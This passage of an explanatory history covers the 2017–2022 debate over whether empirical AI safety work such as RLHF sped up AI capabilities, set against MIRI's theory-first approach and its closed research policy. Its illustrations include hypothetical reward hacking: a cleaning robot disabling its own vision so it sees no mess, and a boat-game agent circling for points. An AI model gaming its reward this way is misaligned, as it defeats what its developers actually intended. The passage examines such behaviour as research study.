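# Early worries that empirical safety research accelerated AI capabilities

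## The worry and the research it concerned

From about 2017, some people who feared catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argued that experimental work on AI safety was bringing the danger closer. In their view, nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe, and finding out will take years. Safety methods that work on present-day systems tend to make those systems more useful, which attracts money and talented people to AI and speeds up progress. The methods may therefore leave their inventors less time than they were counting on to make very powerful AI safe.

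The argument depends on the distinction between an AI system's capabilities and its alignment. Capabilities are what a system can do, such as beating the best human players at Go, whether or not it does what people want. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, gave an example of misalignment in Wiblin's interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). In a boat-racing game, a system could score the most by circling a small lagoon full of targets and never finishing the race.

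Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, used a slightly different milestone and gave a more than 10% chance that, by 2036, AI would have an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If one laboratory publishes a method in 2017 that another would have published in 2019, the effect is only that the method arrives two years earlier. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities, so that the gap between them narrows. A clear example would be a tool that exposes hidden flaws in a system without making the system more capable.

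Much of the dispute concerns one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule for awarding points, and the system learns by trial and error to collect them. This works for chess, where a short script can recognise checkmate, but nobody can write such a rule for good conversation. In RLHF, people instead compare two samples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second learning program, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict what people will prefer, and the system trains to score well on those predictions. People then compare samples of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Because the reward model does nearly all the scoring, people need to judge only a small fraction of the system's behaviour. OpenAI and DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory, published a joint paper on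 the method in June 2017. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI called the work representative of what its safety team did.

### Two styles of research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on the mathematics of reasoning and agency. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They used "aligned" only for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and held that good behaviour in tests, however extensive, could not justify confidence in such a system. As one reason, they cited an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that gives off a regular signal. The program's solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals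 from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to state exactly what problem an intelligent system solves, and then explain why a particular design solves it. They drew an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree in practice, but without the idea it would be hard to explain why a working program's shortcuts should succeed. MIRI hoped to develop a similar idealised description of intelligence in general. Its open problems included how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how to reason reliably with limited powers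 of deduction, and how to reason about agents more intelligent than oneself.

Soares and Fallenstein also chose their topics to try to make differential progress. They kept to tools specifically for designing aligned systems and left out work that would help with intelligent systems in general. They granted that application has often come before theory, but thought that order was unacceptable when mistakes kill people. The theory camp consists of researchers who agreed that alignment first needs new conceptual foundations.

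Empirical researchers build and test alignment methods on current machine-learning systems. Their agenda came largely from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that talk of superintelligence led to needless speculation and wrote instead about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The paper listed five problems on which experiments could start at once and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

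| What goes wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disables its own vision, so that it finds no mess |
| Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | Scalable oversight | Has to treat a stray sweet wrapper and a stray phone differently, with few chances to ask the owner |
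| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Distributional shift | Takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

RLHF was an attempt to address reward hacking and scalable oversight. Amodei wanted each problem to have a small version in current systems and a large one in future systems. For example, a speech recogniser trained on American speakers fails badly on British ones, and a far more powerful system might fail in the same way, with much worse consequences, when it moves from a simulation into the real world. In a remark to *Wired*, quoted in Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), he advised studying "the relatively mundane things that go wrong" in current systems. He told Wiblin that he was suspicious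 of any research without an experimental feedback loop, because people fool themselves easily.

The disagreement about method reflected a disagreement about how likely disaster was. Amodei took human extinction seriously as an extreme but unlikely outcome. He rejected the view, which he attributed to people at places like MIRI, that disaster was the default or that avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem. Dewey, who ran the AI programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, found an equally wide range of opinion among researchers. Some expected the work of making AI effective to solve alignment along the way, while others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to tackle. Losing a few months would matter little to the first group but a great deal to the second, for whom time was what the field lacked most.

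Theoretical and empirical safety research overlapped. MIRI (2016) planned to spend about half its research effort on systems resembling present-day machine learning, though still using formal models and theoretical tools. A year later, MIRI was collaborating with DeepMind on a research project and hiring software engineers to test safety ideas, while keeping some exploratory work private for fear of shortening AI timelines (*2017 Updates and Strategy*, 2017).

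### Who worked where

Very few people did this research. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) lists seven research fellows at MIRI at the end of 2016, which made it the largest technical group. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new, and OpenAI and Google Brain had an estimated 0.5 to 1.5. These figures rest partly on anecdotes about hiring. Spending on AI safety across all organisations rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. By July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join a few weeks later. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical safety research at roughly 600 full-time equivalents.

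Numbers this small make it hard to believe that safety researchers moved AI as a whole very far, but they don't settle the matter. In jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a discussion that summer, Amodei said that machine learning had many more promising directions than researchers, so what people explored depended heavily on their interests. In a field like that, two or three able people can bring a neglected topic forward by years.

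### How safety work might speed AI up

Safety research could accelerate capabilities most directly by being useful for machine learning in general. Amodei said openly that learning from human preferences made goals easier to specify, which helps safety, and also let machine learning take on tasks that had been out of reach because nobody could write down the goal. He thought all safety work should aim to be worth doing as ordinary machine-learning research, since that would keep it tied to results. A critic would call this wider usefulness a capabilities externality, a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research.

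Amodei also argued from differential progress. As jefftk summarised it, an intelligent system has to predict, act, and hold complex goals. Research on prediction and action had advanced much faster than research on goals, and the danger was that specifying complex goals would still be unfamiliar when very powerful systems arrived. Research on goals therefore needed to catch up. The argument is reasonable, but Amodei also said that, for the time being, the difficulty of specifying goals mostly limited the problems to which people could apply learning systems. Work on specifying goals would then remove an obstacle to commercial use as well as reduce a risk, and the argument doesn't show which effect is larger.

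Safety research could also accelerate capabilities through scaling, which means improving models by using more parameters, data and computing power. Some failures may appear only in strong systems, so anyone who wants to observe them has a motive to build, or help build, something more capable. Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, and suggested that this was one reason the problem had received so little study. When an audience member asked Dewey about slowing AI down, he doubted that safety and capabilities were two separate technologies in a race, because in his experience much safety research needed a certain amount of capability to work with. An early and mild example was Universe, OpenAI's platform for training software agents on thousands of browser games. Amodei was excited about it as a test bed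 for safety, but it was equally a tool for training more general agents. OpenAI scaled it back for technical reasons unrelated to this worry.

The remaining way safety research could speed up capabilities is by bringing people and reputation to frontier labs, the organisations building the most capable AI systems of their day. Amodei reported that OpenAI's general view was that safety work has to happen at the forefront of AI, where researchers can also get safety measures into whatever system the lab finally builds. AI Impacts found that several key researchers had already left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI also received a $30 million grant for general support from Open Philanthropy in March 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Amodei said that OpenAI did not lower its machine-learning standard for safety applicants, so the people it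 hired for safety could also have done capabilities work. Wiblin, whose organisation 80,000 Hours gives career advice, reassured readers that anyone who trained in machine learning and then decided against safety would have excellent "exit opportunities", but someone who holds the worry would see those opportunities as the problem.

Each way that safety research might accelerate capabilities requires different evidence. Researchers can compare a model before and after RLHF, but that experiment cannot show whether a safety team made a lab more attractive to recruits or investors.

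### Questions that people ran together

Experiments can largely show whether a piece of safety research improved AI systems. Whether other people would soon have done the same work anyway is a historical question. Judging whether the gain in safety outweighed the harm from faster AI progress requires answers to both questions and a view of how dangerous AI is.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), written soon after the release of ChatGPT, defended his work at OpenAI. One commenter argued that his contribution was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it also advanced AI capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it was bound to happen, and that a harmful side effect must be weighed against the benefits before judging the work harmful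 overall.

He was right on both points, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a safety team publishes a method two years before anyone else would have, and the method makes the whole field 1% faster during those two years. Powerful AI then arrives about a week early, but safety researchers have had the method for two extra years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what they learn in that time and on whether the 1% figure is roughly right.

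The example is also a problem for defenders of the work. If rivals were only months behind, the team did little to speed up AI, but it also did little for safety that would not have happened anyway. A defender who claims that the work helped safety a lot and barely accelerated AI has to explain why the head start mattered so much more for safety than for capabilities. Safety researchers might have used the head start unusually well, or a purely commercial team might have produced a worse version of the method.

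The value of the interval depends on whether lessons from present-day systems carry over to dangerous ones. Amodei said in 2017 that they might not, and that his projects could turn out to be "mostly just ML work" with no bearing on the systems people eventually build. He said he would be fairly happy in that case, since safety research would have had to wait until later anyway. By the critics' reasoning, this would be the worst outcome, because the work would have hastened powerful AI without teaching anyone how to make it safe.

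## What was said at the time, 2017 to 2020

The early dispute about OpenAI was over openness rather than safety research. When the lab launched in December 2015, its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, said they would make whatever it developed available to everyone. Scott Alexander, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), pictured the result as a race between two scientists. Dr. Good will test an AI until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first and has the advantage, because skipping the tests is quicker. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good's team and give it a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

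The argument depends on the assumptions that AI could go quickly from modest to superhuman ability and that it would be hard to control. Alexander accepted that if both assumptions were false, openness would be useful because it would stop any one company from monopolising AI. He did not object to safety research. He guessed that OpenAI might be a desperate gamble by a careful researcher who, with so many careless teams rushing ahead, had to get in front to do any safety research at all.

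The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing code and scientific ideas could speed up AI and leave "less time to prepare". He thought safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so extra openness would help the rest of AI more than it helped them. This is the worry about differential progress, but Bostrom thought the effect fairly weak, because a little more openness would change the speed of AI only modestly. He was more concerned that openness would make the final stage of the race closer. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six more months, or makes it run a hundred times slower. A lab with a long lead could accept the delay or the slower system, but a lab with rivals close behind would have to give up its lead to do so.

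Bostrom also gave reasons to want AI sooner. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so an early arrival matters a great deal to people alive now, and powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war. He judged that openness about safety techniques was probably good, and was more doubtful about openness in AI science generally. That advice works only if people can distinguish safety techniques from other AI science. A month after Bostrom's article reached print, OpenAI and DeepMind published their paper on learning from human preferences, which belonged in both categories.

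### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it would grant OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership and depends much less on what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do.

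Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organisations that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

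Open Philanthropy never listed faster AI progress as a downside in the write-up. It acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, but treated this as something that qualified OpenAI for the grant. It had considered the dispute over openness, since it cited Alexander's post and said that it had once disagreed with OpenAI about distributing AI widely but no longer knew of any clear disagreement. People at Open Philanthropy may still have considered timelines, because it also said that explaining its full reasoning about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". It planned to ask, before any renewal, whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk.

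The write-up ends with a disclosure of personal ties. Besides working at OpenAI, Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers' views when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind. Sarah Constantin commented that April that the grant looked like nepotism from the outside. She didn't object to a funder finding candidates through friends, but thought it should then judge them by impersonal criteria. Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of OpenAI with other groups working on AI safety.

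### Hoffman's dilemma

Constantin was responding to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay by Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano. Hoffman argued that money given to solve the problem of AI risk had made the problem worse, whether or not OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence.

DeepMind once had a comfortable lead, so it had time to stop and check its work. OpenAI was now a credible competitor, and by publishing its results it was helping to create others. Hoffman thought a race would be most dangerous if an AI could at some point improve itself faster than people could react, because its builders would then have only one chance to get safety right. Each team might skip precautions for fear that another would release something dangerous first.

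If the research had little to do with superintelligence, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the real problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other AI safety organisations combined, and Karnofsky would also be spending scarce time on the lab. People who heard about AI safety and wanted to help would find that an organisation devoted to short-term capabilities dominated the field's public image.

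Hoffman thought this second case, in which faster progress did no harm, was more likely. He wrote that it would be very good to develop and share useful AI that was not close to superintelligence. In the comments he suggested that OpenAI's main effect might be to absorb unjustified excitement, which would slow down both AI and AI safety, but safety more. He also presumed that its researchers would otherwise be doing AI research elsewhere. Hoffman attacked OpenAI on safety grounds, but he believed it was speeding up dangerous AI only in the case he considered less likely. Even when discussing that case, he wrote mainly about rivalry between labs. He praised Christiano's safety research but could not see how it made sense inside a lab that was also advancing capabilities.

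Several people disputed the idea of a race between two labs. One commenter pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups older than OpenAI. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind, but noted that Open Philanthropy had singled out the same two labs. Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an international race was under way and blamed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the South Korean Go player Lee Sedol. He expected governments in East Asia to respond with huge investments whatever OpenAI did. He thought the best hope was to make progress on safety as fast as possible, and that OpenAI was helping.

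Christiano answered on 4 April 2017, speaking only for himself. He rejected the charge of distraction because he thought people should be working on alignment for machine learning, although he agreed that OpenAI was not yet investing much in it. He granted that coordination is generally harder among more groups, but thought it nearly as plausible that one more well-intentioned group would help. He asked whether Musk, if he expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively, should really have left them to it because an extra competitor makes things worse, all else being equal. This is a fair reply to the claim that a new lab must do harm, but it depends on OpenAI being more committed to safety than its rivals, which Hoffman had no reason to assume.

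Christiano argued that access to research results from 2017 would do little to determine who could take part in advanced AI later, and that computing hardware and skilled researchers would matter more. That is a good reason not to worry much about OpenAI's papers, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI as an employer, since a lab that attracts and trains researchers adds to the supply of skilled people, which he thought would be scarce.

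The commenters also disagreed about whether safety researchers should be close to mainstream machine learning. Jeffrey Ladish wrote that AI researchers would take safety seriously only from people who had made real advances in the field, which MIRI could not offer. He treated those advances purely as a source of influence. Constantin worried that people could move from machine learning into safety and back without hurting their careers, and would therefore want to believe that the two were much the same. She called the idea that "AI safety is basically like ML" a "dangerously seductive meme". She thought the central problem would require new fields of mathematics or computer science, but also that strong AI was a long way off, so she feared that people would neglect the hard problem, not that they would run out of time.

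Hoffman and Christiano came closest to the root of their disagreement in a short exchange about whether safety needed to be a separate subject. Hoffman thought it more likely than not that MIRI was right that general AI would need a different kind of safety work. He said that if methods for ordinary machine learning turned out to be enough, safety was just part of capabilities research. Christiano asked why that followed. It does not follow if, as Amodei argued that summer, companies left to themselves would do too little of the work.

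### Who mentioned acceleration

The plainest complaint about speed came from a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people concerned about AI risk, where Hoffman had also posted *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. The commenter wrote that Gym and Universe, sets of training tasks for software agents that OpenAI had released for anyone to use, had probably made the world slightly worse "by slightly accelerating AI progress". The commenter added that the harm might be worth it if a better reputation allowed OpenAI to spread concern about safety.

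By 2017, a commenter had publicly blamed Universe, which Amodei valued as a test bed for safety, for speeding up AI. But the commenter was objecting to the software's release and did not discuss its use in safety research. Another reader of the essay thought OpenAI would speed up AI research and change the culture of the field. This reader thought the speedup might be modestly bad, because it left less time for other research, or slightly good, if more basic research led to better designs. The reader saw the cultural change as a fairly large benefit. Both readers thought the acceleration was real but small.

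Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, asked what the grant had bought. Some people thought that Open Philanthropy had got its seat cheaply, since $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman replied that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted something else, namely Open Philanthropy's public support. He feared that a year later, donors new to the subject would take the grant as a sign that people who cared about AI safety approved of OpenAI. One commenter knew of nobody who had drawn that conclusion. Another pointed out that the billion dollars was only pledged, so the grant might matter more than it seemed. Hoffman answered that in that case, Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging an organisation that made AI more dangerous.

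It is still unclear whether the grant sped OpenAI up. Years afterwards, someone who had reviewed the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky concluded that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant, but with less money would probably have raised funds and created its for-profit company somewhat earlier than 2019. If that is right, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's commercialization. A sceptic replied that frontier research is unpredictable and compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. On those invented numbers, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance of success, but adds less than 0.2 percentage points for a lab that could already pay for 500 draws. The grant's effect therefore depends on how much of the promised billion OpenAI could have used.

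### How empirical researchers spoke

In July 2017, Wiblin asked Amodei whether people might be exaggerating the risks of AI and merely delaying something very useful. Amodei compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire. He said he was not trying to slow AI down and thought of his research as broadening it. He then raised the subject of acceleration himself, to reassure people who wanted AI soon: "If anything maybe it accelerates progress a little bit". He added that this was probably a minor effect.

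Wiblin also asked whether it would be good or bad for AI to arrive sooner. Amodei said that for safety alone, it is always good to have more time. Together with his earlier remark, this implies that his own work did some harm to safety. He did not make that connection, but he did give reasons to think the harm was small. Researchers might be unable to solve some of the hardest problems until the last couple of years before general AI, in which case a delay would only postpone the rush. Wiblin compared this to a student who always writes the essay the night before it is due, so the date of the deadline hardly matters.

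Politics also affected Amodei's answer. A couple of years earlier he had often argued for building general AI soon, while the world was fairly peaceful. By 2017, with North Korea developing long-range missiles and Western politics unsettled, he was no longer sure. He thought the whole field determined the timing and he could not control it, so he preferred to work on what he could influence, including cooperation between labs. OpenAI and DeepMind had collaborated partly to make a race less likely, and it helped that he had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while. He hoped the same approach would work with many more organisations but did not expect it to be easy.

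Amodei was surely right that one researcher had little control over the pace of AI, but this is harder to apply to a research programme that he hoped others would join. He wanted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to set a new direction for the field, and he advised people interested in safety to train in machine learning and apply to the leading labs. If many people took that advice, their combined effect on progress could be much larger than his own.

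Amodei gave a fuller defence of the overlap between safety and ordinary research in his conversation with jefftk the same month. jefftk asked why anyone needed to do safety work for altruistic reasons if it should also be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, and companies also want systems that do as they are told. Amodei answered that companies will tend to underinvest in research on safety and transparency because it is difficult and brings more benefit in the long run than in the short run. This answers Hoffman's suggestion that useful safety work would be part of capabilities research. It also implies that the work has some commercial value from the start, which critics later held against RLHF.

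Amodei also told jefftk that the danger would be much higher if general AI needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling", because research on goals would have less time to catch up with the rest of the field. So he agreed with the critics that short timelines were dangerous, but he thought they made practical safety work more urgent.

Readers of LessWrong had discussed the preference-learning paper when it came out in June 2017, and nobody there mentioned acceleration. The main complaint was about method. One reader, who had worked on the mathematics of decision theory, disliked how much the system relied on settings its designers had found by trial and error. Amodei replied that the team had deliberately taken a standard learning system, with all its "black magic", and shown that they could make it do what people wanted without adding much more. The reader thanked him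 and called the paper the most hopeful thing he had seen about AI progress in years. As Amodei's defence shows, the method was easy to adopt because it could be attached to existing systems with few changes, and in 2017 people sympathetic to theory could see that as good news.

In a 2018 interview, Christiano discussed where safety researchers should work. He described two jobs. The first was to work out how to build an aligned system, which researchers could do without being at the very best lab, as long as their colleagues were reasonably good at machine learning. The second was to make sure that whoever eventually built a very powerful system used that knowledge. He thought it was "quite important" for this that alignment researchers work inside the project, because he saw no other practical way for the knowledge to reach it. They did not have to guess the right lab years ahead. They could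 work at one of several likely labs, and he hoped that safety researchers and labs would seek each other out once a dangerous system seemed only two years away.

This was a narrower argument for joining frontier labs than OpenAI's general view that safety work has to happen at the forefront. If a good but second-rank lab is enough for the research itself, the need for experiments is a weak reason to push the frontier forward. Christiano had also moved slightly towards Hoffman's view on the number of labs. He now said that people interested in alignment should start new AI projects only if they had a significant reason, because agreements are harder to reach among many developers, though he did not think this problem was very serious.

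He also noticed that alignment mattered commercially. He said robots were becoming capable enough that the difficulty of telling them what to do was starting to limit their use. He welcomed this because it would make the problem obvious to machine-learning researchers and bring more of them to work on it. Someone worried about timelines would have added that removing the limit would also make robots more profitable.

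### OpenAI's record in 2020

In August 2020, a few months before Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk. The user's friends had been raising the question because of GPT-3, OpenAI's new large language model, and because the lab was putting so much into capabilities. The user had found only one earlier post on the subject, from three years before, and wondered whether the community had failed to debate it. Another participant disagreed, saying that Hoffman and Alexander had prompted a good discussion around the time of OpenAI's launch.

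One respondent argued directly that OpenAI might bring general AI closer, because it seemed to be trying to get there as fast as possible by a different route from DeepMind's. The respondent reasoned that a second lab trying the same approach adds little, but a lab trying a new one may succeed where the others would have failed. The respondent was also grateful for OpenAI's safety work and thought the lab gave Christiano and others more support and engineering help than they would have had elsewhere. They admired its caution about releasing models and its cap on investors' profits, and warned that their overall opinion could easily change.

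A former MIRI employee replied that the question had no answer without a baseline. One could compare the real world with a world in which everyone at OpenAI vanished, or with one in which the lab closed and its staff found other jobs. The user who had asked the question chose the second comparison. This makes OpenAI's effect smaller, because most of its researchers would presumably have continued AI research elsewhere. The remaining effect comes from bringing them together in a lab, which gives them money and computing power, steers those who don't much care which problem they work on, and shapes the opinions of those who pick up their views on risk from colleagues. The former MIRI employee could not say what the net effect was, but thought that people who took safety seriously should consider working at OpenAI, especially on its safety teams.

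He also explained why a public debate was difficult. The people who know a lab best are close to it and have reasons to be careful, and it is much more awkward to name three researchers who seem to be increasing the risk than three who seem to be reducing it. Hoffman had found a similar reluctance in 2017. He had discussed OpenAI with many people concerned about AI risk, and none would say, as their own opinion, that the original plan had been a good idea. Few had criticised it in public, though, so more people probably had doubts than wrote them down.

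Written criticism of human feedback goes back at least to April 2017, two months before the RLHF paper, but it concerned whether the method could work. In a comment on Hoffman's essay, Christiano reported that most MIRI researchers thought people would never manage to control arbitrarily powerful learning systems this way, while he put the chances of his overall approach at about even. Zvi Mowshowitz, another commenter, sided mostly with MIRI. Nobody in these exchanges argued that RLHF would bring dangerous AI closer by making systems more useful. MIRI was worried about shortening timelines, but in 2017 it applied the worry to its own unpublished ideas, and in 2018 it made secrecy the default for new results. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, later recalled earlier arguments about RLHF, and by 2023 commenters had put the objection that RLHF sped up AI to Christiano in writing. By then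 ChatGPT had shown how commercially valuable the method was, so it is hard to know how clearly anyone had foreseen this.

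## The theory camp's case against experiments, and the replies

Most of the explicit case against experimental safety work dates from September 2021 to the end of 2022, and much of it appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who ran it, made the case in essays and online discussions, often with help from their colleague Rob Bensinger. The reasoning began earlier, with MIRI's worries about its own work. In November 2018, MIRI stopped publishing most of its results and, in explaining why, described how an idea meant for safety could speed up AI.

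### MIRI's closed research

MIRI (2018) called its new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because release promised a specific gain in safety. The policy accompanied a new research programme, which looked for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the start. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors and leaves its designers unsure how the finished system works. MIRI was writing software to test its ideas and hiring engineers, so it had no objection to experiments as such. But it did not want to work on making current systems more robust, because it expected an advanced AI built on similar principles to be too opaque to align.

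MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. It gave the example of infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid the confusion because later mathematicians found better concepts and passed them on. MIRI suspected that existing ideas about "optimisation", and about "aiming" a powerful AI at a goal, were still as confused as ideas about infinity were in 1700.

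An insight of this kind might or might not speed up AI, and MIRI gave an example of each. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This shows how large the error could be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If alignment theory turned out like that, MIRI would want to spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory, the other example, can't sort pictures of cats on its own, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily, and researchers still think in its terms. An alignment theory of that sort might open new routes to powerful AI, and MIRI was much less sure that publishing it would do good.

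MIRI could not tell in advance which sort of insight it would find, and thought the consequences might take five or ten years to emerge. It therefore favoured delay, possibly for a very long time. It added that the danger was smaller if timelines were short, because an abstract theory would then have little time to influence how people built AI. Experiments on current systems differ because developers can use the results in their next model.

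Fear of speeding up AI was only one reason for the policy. MIRI also wanted to save the time spent writing papers, and doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas. It compared them to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. The most unusual reason was psychological. MIRI's researchers reported shying away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them explore an idea before worrying about whether to publish it.

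MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit people and judge their work, and would get less feedback from researchers elsewhere. Donors would have less evidence of whether the work deserved support. If a result was released late, others would have less time to build on it, and some would waste effort rediscovering it. MIRI still expected to make faster progress overall.

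MIRI applied the worry strictly to its own theoretical work. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and it involved no practical engineering. By contrast, MIRI praised Christiano, who was then developing RLHF at OpenAI, as "a top-tier researcher" working directly on the core problems of alignment. Whatever MIRI thought of RLHF in 2018, it did not treat one of the method's main inventors as making matters worse.

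### The argument in four steps

By 2022 the worry had become a case against much of the safety field. Nobody set it out in exactly this form, but taken together the main texts make the following argument:

1. The hardest part of alignment needs conceptual work that takes many years, however many people join in.
2. Experiments on current AI systems mostly deal with other problems, which developers have to solve anyway to make useful products.
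3. Solving those problems brings dangerous AI closer.
4. Experiments therefore use up time that the conceptual work needs, and what researchers learn from them is not worth the loss.

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) makes the clearest case for the claim about slow conceptual work. Soares supposes that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year tasks that many people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If general AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anyone who brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the 25-year tasks, even if they complete all 900 years of the divisible work in exchange. Soares was answering researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities.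 On these numbers that defence fails, because progress on the divisible work cannot make up for time lost on the 25-year tasks.

Soares based the 25-year tasks on the history of science. Einstein needed years of concentrated thought to develop general relativity, and Alexander Grothendieck needed years to rebuild algebraic geometry. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation that has learned the old concepts but is young enough to replace them. *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, uses the same point against leaving safety research until the last moment. Researchers will by then be in a hurry, and hiring ten times as many people will not make conceptual work go ten times faster.

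One reader of Soares's note found this persuasive only if alignment needs a complete theory. A rougher "craft" of alignment might be good enough for systems of about human ability, which could then help people align the next ones. The craft would have to stay ahead of capabilities at each stage, but nobody would need to wait 25 years for a theory. Another reader noted that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theoretical work, whereas engineering speeds up greatly when more people join, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet engineering, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once researchers had a framework, a huge number of engineers could help fill it in. Much of the dispute is about whether such a framework already exists. Christiano thought training on human judgements was a workable start on one, but Yudkowsky disagreed.

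Soares's example also makes a small speed-up look more harmful than it usually would be, because it assumes that AI arrives just after the 25-year conceptual work is finished. If general AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the work would already be too late. Nobody knows the date, so suppose for illustration that every date in the next 50 years is equally likely. Bringing AI two years closer then cuts the chance of finishing the work in time from 50% to 46%, a loss that most research projects wouldn't justify. Bringing it one week closer cuts the chance by only about 0.04 percentage points. To reach his conclusion, Soares needs an estimate of how much a project speeds up AI as well as a claim about slow research.

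A reader asked him for exactly that. The reader thought that nearly everything people do affects timelines a little, and that other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will build AI, often matter more. The reader cared most about the time between people understanding roughly how general AI will work and facing a strongly superintelligent system, and guessed that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping working systems close to the limits of what was possible might lengthen it. Someone else expected the period to be negative, because people would probably build a superintelligence before they understood how it worked. This disagreement may help explain why the two sides could not agree on the value of a few weeks.

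#### Do experiments miss the hard part?

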